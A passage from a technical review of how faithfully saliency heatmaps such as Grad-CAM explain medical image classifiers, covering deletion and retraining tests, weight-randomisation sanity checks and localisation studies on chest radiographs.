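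| Ranked first | Probability during deletion | Deletion area | Insertion area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube | 0.90, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.81 |
| Air pocket | 0.90, 0.90, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.64 |

The map that ranks the tube first wins both tests, as it should in a test of faithfulness.

The result is less clear if the network has more evidence than it needs. Suppose either the tube or the air pocket alone is enough for a probability of 0.90. Removing the tube then changes nothing, and the curve falls only after the air pocket is removed too. Both rankings get the same deletion area, and a reader could wrongly conclude from the flat start of the curve that the top patch was irrelevant. The network of Zech and colleagues would be hard to test this way because it recognised the hospital from most parts of the image.

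Deletion and insertion can also rank maps differently. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) found that sharply focused maps do better in deletion and spread-out maps do better in insertion. It prefers deletion because the important early steps use images still close to the original, whereas insertion starts from an almost entirely black image.

Researchers could delete cells of the last feature maps instead of pixels. With a pooling head, removing a cell lowers the score by exactly M(i,j)/Z, so ranking the cells by their CAM values always gives the smallest possible area. Because this result follows from the algebra, the test adds information only if it alters the image.

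### Images unlike any radiograph

No radiograph in the training data has black squares on it, so the network was never trained to handle them. The probability may fall because the squares hide evidence the network uses, or because the unfamiliar squares distort its output. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) calls this distortion missingness bias and notes that it can make a network misclassify images that still contain the relevant features. Air also appears black on a chest radiograph, so a black square at the edge of the lung might even add evidence for a pneumothorax.

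One reply is to retrain the network. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) describes ROAR ("remove and retrain"), which removes the highest-ranked pixels from every image in the collection and trains a new network on what is left. Because the new network was trained on images with gaps, a fall in its accuracy means that the missing pixels held information.

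This test takes a lot of computing. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks for each heatmap method and each share of pixels removed, so comparing five methods at five levels would take 125 training runs. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information*, Zhang, Khakzar and colleagues (2021) ran the test only on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs, because of the computing required.

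*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that the retrained network may also learn from the positions of the deleted pixels. For example, if a heatmap traces a chest tube precisely, deleting the highlighted pixels leaves a hole in the shape of the tube.

A deeper objection is that ROAR tests a different network from the one that made the heatmaps. Suppose the original network relied on the tube, and the new one, trained on images with the tubes removed, learns to recognise the air pocket. Its accuracy may hardly fall, and the heatmaps would then fail the test even though they correctly marked what the original network used. ROAR shows whether the marked pixels were necessary for the task, not whether the original network used them.

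Another reply is to use a less conspicuous filler. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, estimate each missing pixel from its neighbours and add a little noise. With this filler, heatmap methods ranked nearly the same with and without retraining. The rank correlation was 0.84 when they removed the most important pixels first and 0.94 when they removed the least important first. They therefore skip retraining in their test, which they call ROAD, for "remove and debias".

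*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that both tests favour blurred heatmaps. This helps Grad-CAM, whose maps are always blurred because they are enlarged from a coarse grid. Zhang, Khakzar and colleagues had suspected this when Grad-CAM did slightly better than their own method in ROAR. The difference disappeared after they smoothed their maps.

A generative network can fill the gap with realistic tissue. *Interpreting Medical Image Classifiers by Optimization Based Counterfactual Impact Analysis* (2020) used this method on mammograms. The classifier's AUROC was 0.89 on the original images and 0.88 after filler replaced healthy tissue, so the filling itself had little effect on performance. When filler replaced only tumour masses, the AUROC fell to 0.83.

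The same is possible for chest radiographs. Sogancioglu, Belli and colleagues (2018), in *Chest X-ray Inpainting with Deep Generative Models*, trained three such networks on 1.2 million patches from 60,000 healthy radiographs. An experienced observer did poorly at spotting the filled regions. But this approach requires a second network, which can make its own errors. Because that network fills a gap to match the surroundings, it might redraw a tube that crosses the gap.

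### Pneumothorax on a vision transformer

Wollek, Graf and colleagues (2023) made the most detailed comparison on chest radiographs in *Attention-based Saliency Maps Improve Interpretability of Pneumothorax Classification*. They trained a vision transformer on four public collections and explained its pneumothorax predictions with Grad-CAM and TMME (transformer multi-modal explainability). Attention layers calculate how much each image patch draws on every other patch. TMME weights these values by their gradients for the chosen class, drops the negative results, and multiplies the rest from layer to layer to trace each patch's influence on the output, whereas Grad-CAM uses a single layer.

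The researchers replaced patches of 16×16 pixels with patches from another image in which the network detected no pneumothorax, rather than with black, and recalculated the heatmap as they went. They ran the test once replacing the most important patches first, where a smaller area under the curve is better, and once replacing the least important first, where a larger area is better.

They added a test called sensitivity-n, which covers n patches chosen at random rather than by the heatmap's ranking. It does this 200 times and measures how well the heatmap's total over the covered patches correlates with the change in the network's confidence. Repeating the test for different values of n gives a curve, and a larger area under it is better.

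| Test images | Method | Most important first (lower is better) | Least important first (higher is better) | Sensitivity-n (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIIM-ACR | Grad-CAM | 0.12 | 0.37 | 6 |
| | TMME | 0.04 | 0.67 | 14 |
| NIH ChestX-ray14 | Grad-CAM | 0.12 | 0.25 | 4 |
| | TMME | 0.03 | 0.55 | 11 |
| VinDr-CXR | Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.55 | 7 |
| | TMME | 0.02 | 0.73 | 9 |

SIIM-ACR is a set of radiographs on which experts outlined each pneumothorax. TMME performed better in every comparison. On VinDr-CXR, which had only 43 test images with a pneumothorax, the 95% confidence intervals for sensitivity-n overlap almost completely, but the differences are large on the other two sets.

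However, Grad-CAM's ranking did contain information about what the network used. A random ranking would give the same area on average whether one starts from the top or the bottom, but Grad-CAM's areas were 0.12 and 0.37 on SIIM-ACR.

The result also doesn't carry over to a DenseNet-121 with a pooling head, where the algebra supports using Grad-CAM. On transformers, "Grad-CAM" isn't one fixed method. In *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026) list six places inside a transformer block from which researchers can take the values that stand in for feature maps. They examined 175 papers that apply Grad-CAM or a relative to vision transformers and found that most don't fully explain how they adapted it. A different choice of layer might have narrowed or widened the gap that Wollek and colleagues found.

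Wollek and colleagues also asked three radiologists whether the heatmaps were useful for detecting a pneumothorax. The radiologists said yes in 47% of the ratings for TMME and 39% for Grad-CAM. When the network had correctly flagged a pneumothorax, they found the two methods almost equally useful, saying yes in 47 of 90 ratings for TMME and 46 of 90 for Grad-CAM. Most of the difference came from wrong predictions, where they said yes in 41 of 90 ratings for TMME and 27 of 90 for Grad-CAM. The Grad-CAM maps did not improve the radiologists' sensitivity or specificity, but the TMME maps raised their sensitivity from 61% to 64%, or three more cases in 135 readings. The usefulness ratings measure plausibility and usefulness, so they can't confirm the deletion results. Some maps from both methods highlighted a chest tube instead of the pneumothorax.

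### How the test changes the verdict

Other studies of medical vision transformers rate Grad-CAM more highly. Barekatain and Glocker (2025), in *Evaluating the Explainability of Vision Transformers in Medical Imaging*, compared Grad-CAM with gradient attention rollout, a method closely related to TMME, on images of blood cells and breast ultrasound. Grad-CAM gave the most faithful maps when they combined it with DINO, a transformer trained on unlabelled images.

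In September 2026, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, examined how far such verdicts depend on the test. Their transformer sorted breast MRI scans into three classes: no lesion, benign and malignant. They ran the same deletion test with four ways of removing a patch. Three of them painted it black, white or in the darkest shade of the scan. The fourth, attention masking, blocks the patch inside the attention layers, so the network calculates its output as if the patch didn't exist. The table gives the deletion areas, where lower is better:

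| Ranking | Black | White | Darkest shade | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

With black patches, a random ranking does about as well as the best method. The network has three classes, so an average confidence of 0.355 is close to chance. Presumably a few black patches anywhere ruin the prediction, so their order doesn't matter. Grad-CAM does far better than a random ranking when attention masking is used instead.

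Poolpol and colleagues conclude that the methods do no better than random with any fixed shade, but their figures support this only for black. They also stress that the best method changes with the filler, but the top two methods are never more than 0.010 apart and their confidence intervals overlap, so it is safer to treat them as tied.

HiResCAM shows a clearer reversal. It did worse than Grad-CAM in all four columns, where each map explains a single class. The researchers also made class-independent versions by averaging the maps of all three classes and counting negative evidence as positive. Under attention masking, this change raised Grad-CAM's area from 0.336 to 0.475, not far from random, while HiResCAM's stayed almost the same, at 0.421. Either method could therefore look better, depending on which version researchers test.

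HiResCAM's poor results don't contradict the proof by Draelos and Carin, which covers networks with a single fully connected layer after the feature maps. This network has a second transformer there, which combines the slices of the scan. The study is limited to one task and one network, which was right about only 57% of the test scans. Poolpol and colleagues argue, though, that a heatmap should reflect what a network does whether or not the network is right.

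### Recent deletion results on chest X-rays

Similar tests on convolutional networks for chest radiographs showed little difference between heatmap methods. Djoumessi and Berens (2025), in *Soft-CAM*, tested five methods on networks that detect pneumonia. They removed the 15 highest-ranked patches of 33×33 pixels from each radiograph, about 6% of the image. On a ResNet-50, all five methods, including Grad-CAM, had deletion areas of 0.97 or 0.98. On a VGG-16, the areas ranged from 0.91 to 0.93. Removing 30 patches lowered Grad-CAM's area only to 0.95 on the ResNet-50 and 0.86 on the VGG-16.

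An area of 0.97 means that the network kept on average 97% of its confidence without the patches ranked most important. Pneumonia often covers more than 6% of a radiograph, so the remaining patches may have contained enough evidence. Alternatively, all five maps may have been unfaithful. The curves can't distinguish between these explanations, and the published table has no random ranking for comparison. The same maps differed much more in how well they overlapped the experts' boxes. For the ResNet-50, the share of the top 15 patches that touched a box ranged from 0.56 to 0.75, but that measures localisation.

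Djoumessi and Berens propose a network that calculates a map for each class and then averages it to get the score. For a ResNet-50, this is the same arithmetic as a CAM, done in a different order. The new network's area was slightly better, at 0.95, but they had trained it separately, so the 0.02 gap could mean that it is more sensitive to missing patches rather than that its maps are more faithful.

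*CF-CAM* (2025) reports lower deletion areas on chest radiographs from a hospital in Shenzhen: 0.558 for its own new variant of Grad-CAM, 0.587 for Grad-CAM++ and 0.617 for Score-CAM, which weights the feature maps without gradients. It attributes its low figure to the removal of irrelevant regions "without disrupting model predictions". But the area is low only if the prediction collapses early, so a low figure means that the removals did disrupt it. The figure of 0.558 also can't be judged on its own, because the area depends on how patches are removed. In the breast MRI study, changing only the removal method raised the area for a random ranking from 0.355 to 0.512.

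## Whether the heatmap depends on what the network learned

Deletion tests alter the radiograph, so their results depend on what fills the deleted area. Another kind of test alters the network instead. If a heatmap stays the same after random numbers replace the learned weights, it can't explain anything the network learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced two tests based on this idea.

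### Random weights and shuffled labels

In the weight randomisation test, the researchers replace the weights of the network's last layer with random numbers, compute the heatmap again for the same image, and measure how similar it is to the original. They then randomise the layer before it as well, and continue back to the first layer until no learned weights remain. For Inception v3, a network that classifies photographs, they did this in 17 stages. They also ran a version in which they randomised only one layer at a time and kept the learned weights in all the others.

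In a network with a pooling head, the first stage changes the weights wₖ but not the feature maps. In the earlier 2×2 example, channel 1 has a 4 in the top left cell and channel 2 has a 2 in both bottom cells. With the learned weights of 1 and −0.5, Grad-CAM is bright only in the top left. Random weights of 0.3 and 0.8 would give 1.2 in the top left and 1.6 in each bottom cell, so the brightest area would move to the bottom row. But weights of 0.7 and −0.2 would give the same map as the learned weights after rescaling, as would any positive weight for channel 1 with a negative one for channel 2. A quarter of random draws have these signs. Real networks have far more channels, which makes an exact match unlikely, but a single pair of maps is still weak evidence.

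For the second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it predicted more than 95% of the shuffled labels correctly. Such a network has memorised its training images and can only guess the labels of new ones. If its heatmaps resemble those of a network trained on the correct labels, the heatmap method doesn't depend on the relationship between images and labels. As a medical example, they describe a heatmap that stays the same after someone assigns diagnoses to CT scans at random.

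### Which methods changed

Guided backpropagation, which traces the gradient back to the pixels and discards negative values at every ReLU, produced nearly the same maps no matter how many layers had random weights. Guided Grad-CAM maps, which multiply a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map pixel by pixel, also changed little.

Randomizing the network's weights changed its Grad-CAM maps, and training it on shuffled labels broke the bright areas into disconnected pieces. Adebayo and colleagues list Grad-CAM and plain gradients as the methods that passed both tests.

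Later papers often leave out this distinction. For example, *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020), a study of chest radiographs, cites the result as showing that many popular saliency maps are insensitive to random weights or labels, but doesn't name the methods. A reader could easily assume that Grad-CAM is one of them, especially since Guided Grad-CAM did fail.

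Adebayo and colleagues demonstrate the simple cause of these failures with a tiny network that slides one 3×3 filter over the image, applies a ReLU and adds up the results. The gradient at a pixel depends on which of the nine filter positions covering it gave a positive result. This pattern is the same throughout an even area but changes at an edge, so the map outlines objects even if the filter's weights are random. An edge detector, which uses no network, produces very similar pictures. On a chest radiograph, such a map would trace the ribs, the heart and any tubes, and a doctor might well find it plausible.

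Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. This method averages the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one and multiplies them by the pixel values. After the researchers randomised several blocks of layers, a bird in a photograph was still recognisable on the map, and the map still looked like the original when they ignored the signs of the values. But the signs were scrambled, and the rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

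### Measuring the change

One of the measurements in the same study doesn't fit the verdict on Grad-CAM. By the structural similarity index (SSIM), a common measure of how alike two images are, Grad-CAM maps of Inception v3 stayed about as similar to the originals as those of the two methods that failed. The formula suggests a reason. For a small patch of two maps A and B,

SSIM = (2μ_A μ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁) × (2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

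Here μ is the mean of a patch, σ² its variance and σ_AB the covariance of the two patches. C₁ and C₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. The final score is the average over all patches. Identical maps score 1 and unrelated ones score close to 0.

If a patch is blank in both maps, every mean, variance and covariance is 0, and the SSIM formula gives exactly 1. Suppose only one of a map's four patches is bright, and after randomisation a different one is bright instead. The two patches that are blank in both maps score 1 and the other two score about 0, so the SSIM is about 0.5 even though the bright areas don't overlap. Grad-CAM maps tend to have large blank areas because the method sets negative values to zero, so shared blank areas may partly explain their high SSIM.

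### Eight methods on chest radiographs

Arun and colleagues applied the test to chest radiographs and added three criteria. They used 10,675 images from the SIIM-ACR pneumothorax collection, marked with experts' outlines, and 14,863 from a pneumonia collection of the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), marked with boxes. They trained an Inception v3 and a DenseNet-121 on each collection, reaching AUROCs between 0.889 and 0.936. Besides the methods above, they tested a smoothed version of integrated gradients; SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image; and XRAI, which scores regions instead of single pixels.

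To decide what counts as a change, they gave each method its own SSIM threshold: the average similarity between the trained network's maps of 50 random pairs of test images. A method passes if randomising the whole network changes a map at least as much as switching to another patient does. The table gives the SSIM with the threshold in brackets:

| Method | Pneumothorax | Result | Pneumonia | Result |
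|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.250 (0.239) | Fail | 0.173 (0.200) | Pass |
| SmoothGrad | 0.565 (0.314) | Fail | 0.253 (0.315) | Pass |
| Integrated gradients | 0.306 (0.239) | Fail | 0.230 (0.212) | Fail |
| Smoothed integrated gradients | 0.567 (0.501) | Fail | 0.324 (0.600) | Pass |
| Grad-CAM | 0.430 (0.435) | Pass | 0.369 (0.542) | Pass |
| XRAI | 0.814 (0.631) | Fail | 0.723 (0.646) | Fail |
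| Guided backpropagation | 0.355 (0.359) | Pass | 0.234 (0.299) | Pass |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.409 (0.627) | Pass | 0.494 (0.564) | Pass |

Grad-CAM passed on both collections, but on pneumothorax it passed by only 0.005, and the scores had a spread of 0.106. It passed more clearly in the 2026 three-hospital study, where a DenseNet-121's Grad-CAM maps from before and after the researchers reset its head had a correlation of only 0.030.

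Some other results are the opposite of what Adebayo and colleagues found. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM pass here. The plain gradient fails on pneumothorax, even though its maps had the lowest SSIM of all eight methods, because gradient maps of different patients are even less alike. Guided backpropagation stayed above its threshold until the last stage of randomisation, so it would have failed if the test had stopped one stage earlier.

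To measure localisation, Arun and colleagues tested how well the heatmap's value at each pixel predicted whether that pixel lay inside the outline or box marking the disease. They mostly report the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high if the bright pixels lie inside the marked area and cover most of it. XRAI did best of the heatmap methods, scoring 0.224 for pneumothorax and 0.519 for pneumonia. Networks trained directly on the outlines or boxes scored 0.404 and 0.596. The average of all the outlines in the training and validation images, which is the same for every patient, scored 0.142 for pneumothorax, and the average of the boxes scored 0.465 for pneumonia. Grad-CAM did no better than this average on pneumothorax and worse on pneumonia.

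Grad-CAM's results on all four criteria were:

| Criterion | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Localisation, as pixel AUROC | 0.651 (average outline 0.730, trained network 0.874) | 0.809 (average box 0.886, trained network 0.947) |
| SSIM after full randomisation | 0.430, pass | 0.369, pass |
| SSIM between two retrained copies | Below 0.5, fail | Above 0.5, pass |
| SSIM between two architectures | Below 0.5, fail | Above 0.5, pass |

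Other papers usually repeat the finding that all eight methods failed at least one criterion. Grad-CAM passed the randomisation test, but it failed on localisation in both collections and on agreement between networks in one of them.

Grad-CAM's maps located both diseases significantly better when they came from the trained network than from the random one, which is better evidence that Grad-CAM depends on the learned weights. On pneumonia, however, SmoothGrad and smoothed integrated gradients located the disease better with random weights.

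*Gradient-Based Saliency Maps Are Not Trustworthy Visual Explanations* (Venkatesh, Mutasa and colleagues, 2024) also applied four criteria, but to networks that make musculoskeletal diagnoses. Again, Grad-CAM was among the methods that passed the sensitivity test, and no method met all four criteria.

### Agreement between retrained networks

Arun and colleagues tested repeatability by training the Inception v3 a second time from a different random start and comparing the two networks' maps of the same radiographs. To test reproducibility, they compared the Inception v3's maps with the DenseNet-121's. They required an SSIM of at least 0.5, the midpoint of the scale, and also compared the heatmap methods with the networks trained to locate disease. On pneumothorax, two such networks agreed with an SSIM of 0.976, while the best heatmap method, XRAI, reached 0.643.

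The two pneumothorax classifiers had AUROCs of 0.889 and 0.907, but the SSIM between their Grad-CAM maps was below 0.5. Some of this disagreement may come from the coarse 10×10 grid of the networks' last feature maps. Arun and colleagues note that a change in one cell alters a large patch of the enlarged map.

The networks may also have learned different things. If one copy learned to recognise the chest tube and the other the air pocket, faithful maps would disagree. Arun and colleagues accept that two networks need not have the same explanation, but consider some agreement desirable. Low repeatability is therefore not a sign of unfaithful maps, but it limits what a paper can claim. A statement like "neural networks detect a pneumothorax by looking at the top of the lung" may be true of one training run and false of the next. Averaging the maps of five training runs, as Haupt and colleagues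 did, hides such disagreements unless the paper also reports how much the maps varied.

High repeatability isn't necessarily good. An edge detector would score a perfect 1 because it ignores the network. XRAI had the best repeatability on both collections but failed the randomisation test on both. On pneumothorax, its maps of the trained network resembled those of a fully random network (SSIM 0.814) more than those of the second trained copy (0.643). The gap was larger for SmoothGrad, at 0.565 with the random network and 0.176 with the second copy. It seems unlikely that a trained network has more in common with a random one than with another trained copy, so these figures cast doubt on SSIM as a measure of agreement.

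### Disputes over the test

Whether trained and random networks give different heatmaps can depend on the images used in the test. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that an image of a handwritten digit contains nothing except the digit. Both networks could therefore respond mainly to the digit, and a good heatmap method would then give similar maps for both. So they designed tasks in which the two networks should respond to different things. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to tell which images were incomplete. In another, each image paired objects from two groups, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the object from the first group determined the label. Guided backpropagation gave clearly different maps for trained and random networks in both tasks, and in the second task the trained network's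 maps highlighted only the relevant object.

Arun and colleagues' results show a similar effect on chest radiographs. Three of the eight methods failed the test on pneumothorax but passed it on pneumonia, although the formulas and the architecture were the same. Yona and Greenfeld agree that a heatmap should depend on the network, but they suspect that methods pass a carefully designed version of the test too easily for it to distinguish between them.

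Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to the similarity measure. If one of the two maps is pure noise, its covariance with the other is about 0 and the SSIM is close to its minimum, so noise gets nearly the best possible score. Plain gradients in deep networks resemble noise, which may explain part of their success in the original study.

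Their other objection concerns the order. Randomising from the top leaves the lower layers, and so the feature maps they produce, intact for most of the test. For a pooling head with random weights w′ₖ that have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of σ, the new CAM value M′(i,j) = Σₖ w′ₖ Aₖ(i,j) has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of

σ √(Σₖ Aₖ(i,j)²)

If every feature map is near zero in a cell, the heatmap is near zero there too, whatever the weights are. Cells with high values tend to stand out, as either positive or negative evidence. Binder and colleagues prove something similar for a single unit deeper in the network. Suppose the unit receives two groups of activations through random weights, and the groups are equal in size but one is five times as strong as the other. If the strong group's total contribution is positive, the weak group contributes more in only about 6% of draws.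 Some similarity between heatmaps made with different weights is therefore correct.

Randomising a layer may hardly change the output of a network whose connections skip over layers. Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of a ResNet-34 and found that the class scores still correlated with the original ones. The heatmap also stayed nearly the same, as a faithful heatmap should when the output hardly changes.

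They then compared the randomisation test with an occlusion test on 1,000 photographs, in which they replaced the highest-ranked regions with blurred copies. Guided backpropagation did worse than three gradient methods in the randomisation test but clearly better in the occlusion test. They recommend using the randomisation test only to check whether a map responds to the weights, not to rank the methods that pass. They suggest that randomising from the bottom might be more informative because it removes the strong activations first. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) reports results for randomising in both directions and for randomising single layers.

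Whether a method passes depends just as much on the threshold. *Evaluating the overall sensitivity of saliency-based explanation methods* (2023) counts a map as changed if its SSIM with the original is below 0.99. All 16 scores in the chest radiograph table are below that, so every method would pass, including XRAI. *LAYER* (2025), a study of low back pain, instead takes a significant drop in its maps' average strength as confirmation that they depend on learned weights, but the strength could drop while each map kept exactly the same pattern.

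Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test. One of their versions reduces the influence of noise by sampling. The other avoids similarity measures by calculating how much more complex the map becomes when the whole network is random:

(complexity with random weights − complexity with learned weights) / complexity with learned weights

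*On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) applied this version to remote-sensing images and measured complexity by the entropy of the map's histogram, which is higher when the pixel values are more spread out. If the entropy rises from 1.5 to 1.8 bits, the result is 0.2. But a histogram doesn't contain the pixels' positions, so if randomisation moved a bright patch from the left lung to the right without altering its shape, the result would be 0, the same as for an unchanged map.

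The same study also compared the maps of two different classes from one trained network. For a chest X-ray network, this could mean comparing the maps for pneumothorax and for an enlarged heart. Researchers can do this without breaking the network, but two findings can share evidence, and then their maps should look alike.

### A pass without faithfulness

The randomisation test shows only that a map changes when the weights change. A program could seed a random number generator with the network's weights and display the output as a heatmap. Every change to the weights would give a completely different map, so the program would pass the test even though its maps would be meaningless.

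Grad-CAM can also pass the randomisation test while highlighting the wrong area. In the previous section's two-cell example, the left cell's weight alone determines the brightness of both cells, so randomising that weight changes the map. Yet the map is still brightest in the right cell, which the score ignores. The network of Taimeskhanov and colleagues is a real example of this problem.

For a pooling head, the evidence of faithfulness comes from the algebra. The algebra also holds for random weights, so a random network's map accounts for its score as exactly as a trained network's does, even though the random network's score is meaningless. Passing the randomization test adds nothing to this proof, but the test is still a useful check on the software, since a program that accidentally loaded the wrong weights or returned a stored map would fail.

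### Small changes to the image

A heatmap could also fail to follow the prediction when the network stays the same and the radiograph changes slightly. Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2024) tested this on 191,229 radiographs from CheXpert in *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*. They calculated two kinds of tiny alteration to the radiographs. The first changes the prediction, and a sensitive heatmap should change with it. The second is designed to change the heatmap, but a robust heatmap should stay the same as long as the prediction does.

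Zhang and colleagues' measure, the prediction-saliency correlation (PSC), is the correlation between how much the prediction changes and how much the map changes. A value of 1 would mean that the two always change together, and 0 that they are unrelated. Across the seven methods they tested, including Grad-CAM, the best PSC was 0.25 for sensitivity and 0.12 for robustness. They also tested a commercial prototype without access to its internal workings. Their alterations to the radiographs lowered its AUROC by 8.6% without affecting its heatmaps, so a hospital that monitored only the heatmaps would not have noticed. Two radiologists shown 270 pairs of radiographs identified the altered images less than 44.8% of the time.

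For a network with a pooling head, low sensitivity may come from the rescaling, which makes strong and weak evidence look the same. Zhang and colleagues measured changes with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which would also miss a uniformly weaker map because it compares distributions that each add up to 1. An unscaled CAM would show the difference in strength.

Low robustness can also come from the network rather than the heatmap method. If an alteration changes a two-cell CAM from [4.4, 0] to [0, 4.4], the probability stays the same because the head's average ignores position. The map changes completely, but it is still correct because the evidence now comes from the other cell. The network is fragile here, and the heatmap shows this accurately. The PSC can't distinguish this case from one where the map changes for no reason. Zhang and colleagues also designed their alterations to cause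 these failures, so the scores don't show how often ordinary differences between scanners would cause them.

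## Whether the bright area is the disease

Unlike the deletion and randomisation tests, a test of localisation needs experts' outlines of the disease. The CheXlocalize study (2022), led by Adriel Saporta, Pranav Rajpurkar and Matthew Lungren, collected such outlines for ten findings on Stanford's CheXpert images. On two of the findings, heatmaps overlapped with the experts' outlines better than other radiologists' drawings did, so Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* overstated the results when it reported that heatmaps consistently did worse than radiologists.

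### From heatmap to outline

A heatmap has a value at every pixel, whereas an outline only separates inside from outside. To compare them, researchers choose a cut-off and count every pixel above it as part of the heatmap's own outline. Saporta's team used Otsu's method, which tries every possible cut-off. Each one divides the pixels into a bright group and a dark group, which make up shares b and d of the image and have mean values μ_b and μ_d. The method picks the cut-off that gives the largest value of

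b × d × (μ_b − μ_d)²

Suppose a heatmap is a single row of ten cells with the values 0, 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.8, 1, 0.7, 0.1, 0 and 0. A cut-off between 0.2 and 0.7 puts three cells in the bright group and gives 0.127. Moving the cut-off up by one cell gives 0.093, and moving it down by one gives 0.099. The heatmap's outline therefore covers cells 5, 6 and 7, and its brightest point is in cell 6. Three possible expert outlines would give these results:

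| Expert outline | Cells in both | Cells in either | IoU | Hit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells 5 to 8 | 3 | 4 | 0.75 | Yes |
| Cell 6 only | 1 | 3 | 0.33 | Yes |
| Cells 7 to 10 | 1 | 6 | 0.17 | No |

In the second row, the heatmap points to exactly the right place but gets a low IoU because its bright area is larger than the disease. The hit rate doesn't account for the bright area's size or shape, so it is more lenient than IoU.

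Saporta's team first rescaled each map to run from 0 to 1, so the method draws an outline however weak the evidence is. They also tried the cut-off that gave the best IoU on a separate set of images, but this did not significantly change the comparison with radiologists.

A large finding is easier to hit. Gosai, Kavishwar and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Diagnosis*, calculated how often a random guess would succeed on nine of the CheXlocalize findings. They divided each radiograph into 64 squares and found an average hit rate of 11.9%.

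A method can score far above chance by picking the place where a finding usually appears. Gosai and colleagues told GPT-4 which finding was present and asked it to name the square where the finding was most prominent. For an enlarged heart, it consistently chose squares in the centre of the image and scored 89.1%. It chose much the same squares for oedema, where they often lay over the heart instead of the lungs, and scored lower. A fixed guess for each finding is therefore a fairer baseline than random guessing. Arun and colleagues tested one such guess, an average outline, and it matched or beat Grad-CAM.

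### Heatmaps against radiologists

Two radiologists, with 18 and 27 years of experience, outlined the findings on 668 test radiographs from 500 patients. Three others independently outlined the same findings and marked the most representative point of each. All five knew which findings were present. The human benchmark is the agreement between the two groups, so it measures how consistently radiologists mark a finding and is not an upper limit on performance.

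The team trained DenseNet-121, ResNet-152 and Inception-v4 networks. They tested Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and integrated gradients on all three, and four other methods on the DenseNet only. Of these four, Eigen-CAM extracts the main pattern in the feature maps without reference to a class. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation trace the score back through the layers, and occlusion covers one patch of the image at a time.

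Each heatmap was an average over several networks. The main text describes ensembles of 30 networks. According to the methods section, the team saved 120 versions of each architecture from twelve training runs and, for each finding, averaged the predictions and maps of the ten best. The ensemble had a higher IoU than the best single version on all ten findings. Most papers print maps from one network, so their maps probably localise disease less well than these.

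Grad-CAM on the DenseNet-121 generally did best, so the team compared this combination with the radiologists. Its IoU was on average 24.0% lower than theirs and its hit rate 29.4% lower. These differences are relative, so if the radiologists had an IoU of 0.50, an IoU 24% lower would be 0.38. Gosai and colleagues report that without support devices such as tubes and pacemakers, the mean hit rates were 59.9% for Grad-CAM and 80.1% for the radiologists. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* later reported a hit rate of 0.575 for another DenseNet-121 on a similar selection of CheXpert findings, compared with 0.888 for radiologists.

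Results varied widely between findings, which the averages don't show. The heatmaps did worst on lung lesions, with an IoU 76.2% below the benchmark and a hit rate 65.9% below. On atelectasis and consolidation, however, they had a significantly higher IoU than the radiologists, by 128.1% for consolidation.

The consolidation result reflects a low benchmark more than accurate heatmaps. *MedicalPatchNet* (Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues, 2026) lists the radiologists' hit rates from the study as 1.000 for pneumothorax and 0.972 for an enlarged heart, but only 0.510 for consolidation. Radiologists disagree about where a consolidation is, or at least about where it ends, and a heatmap can beat a low benchmark without being accurate. If the radiologists' IoU were 0.10, for example, a heatmap would need only 0.23 to be 128% better. The heatmaps did not significantly beat the radiologists' hit rate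 on any finding.

Localisation also depends heavily on the network. Wienholt and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to a newer network, EfficientNetV2-S, and tested it on the same collection. The hit rate for an enlarged mediastinum was 39.2%, compared with 81.8% for the DenseNet ensemble, although both networks classified the findings well.

### Small and thin findings

Support devices have one of the largest gaps between the network's classification and its heatmaps' localisation. The network recognised them with an AUROC of 0.969, but its heatmaps had an IoU of 0.163 and a hit rate of 0.355, compared with a hit rate of 0.933 for the radiologists.

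The coarse grid is a simpler explanation for the low IoU on devices than the network recognising these patients by something other than their devices. The grid's cells are about 3.5 cm wide on 320-pixel images like those in this study. A tube 0.5 cm wide that runs straight down through six cells covers about 10 cm², while the six cells cover about 74 cm². A heatmap that lit up exactly the right cells would therefore have an IoU of 0.14.

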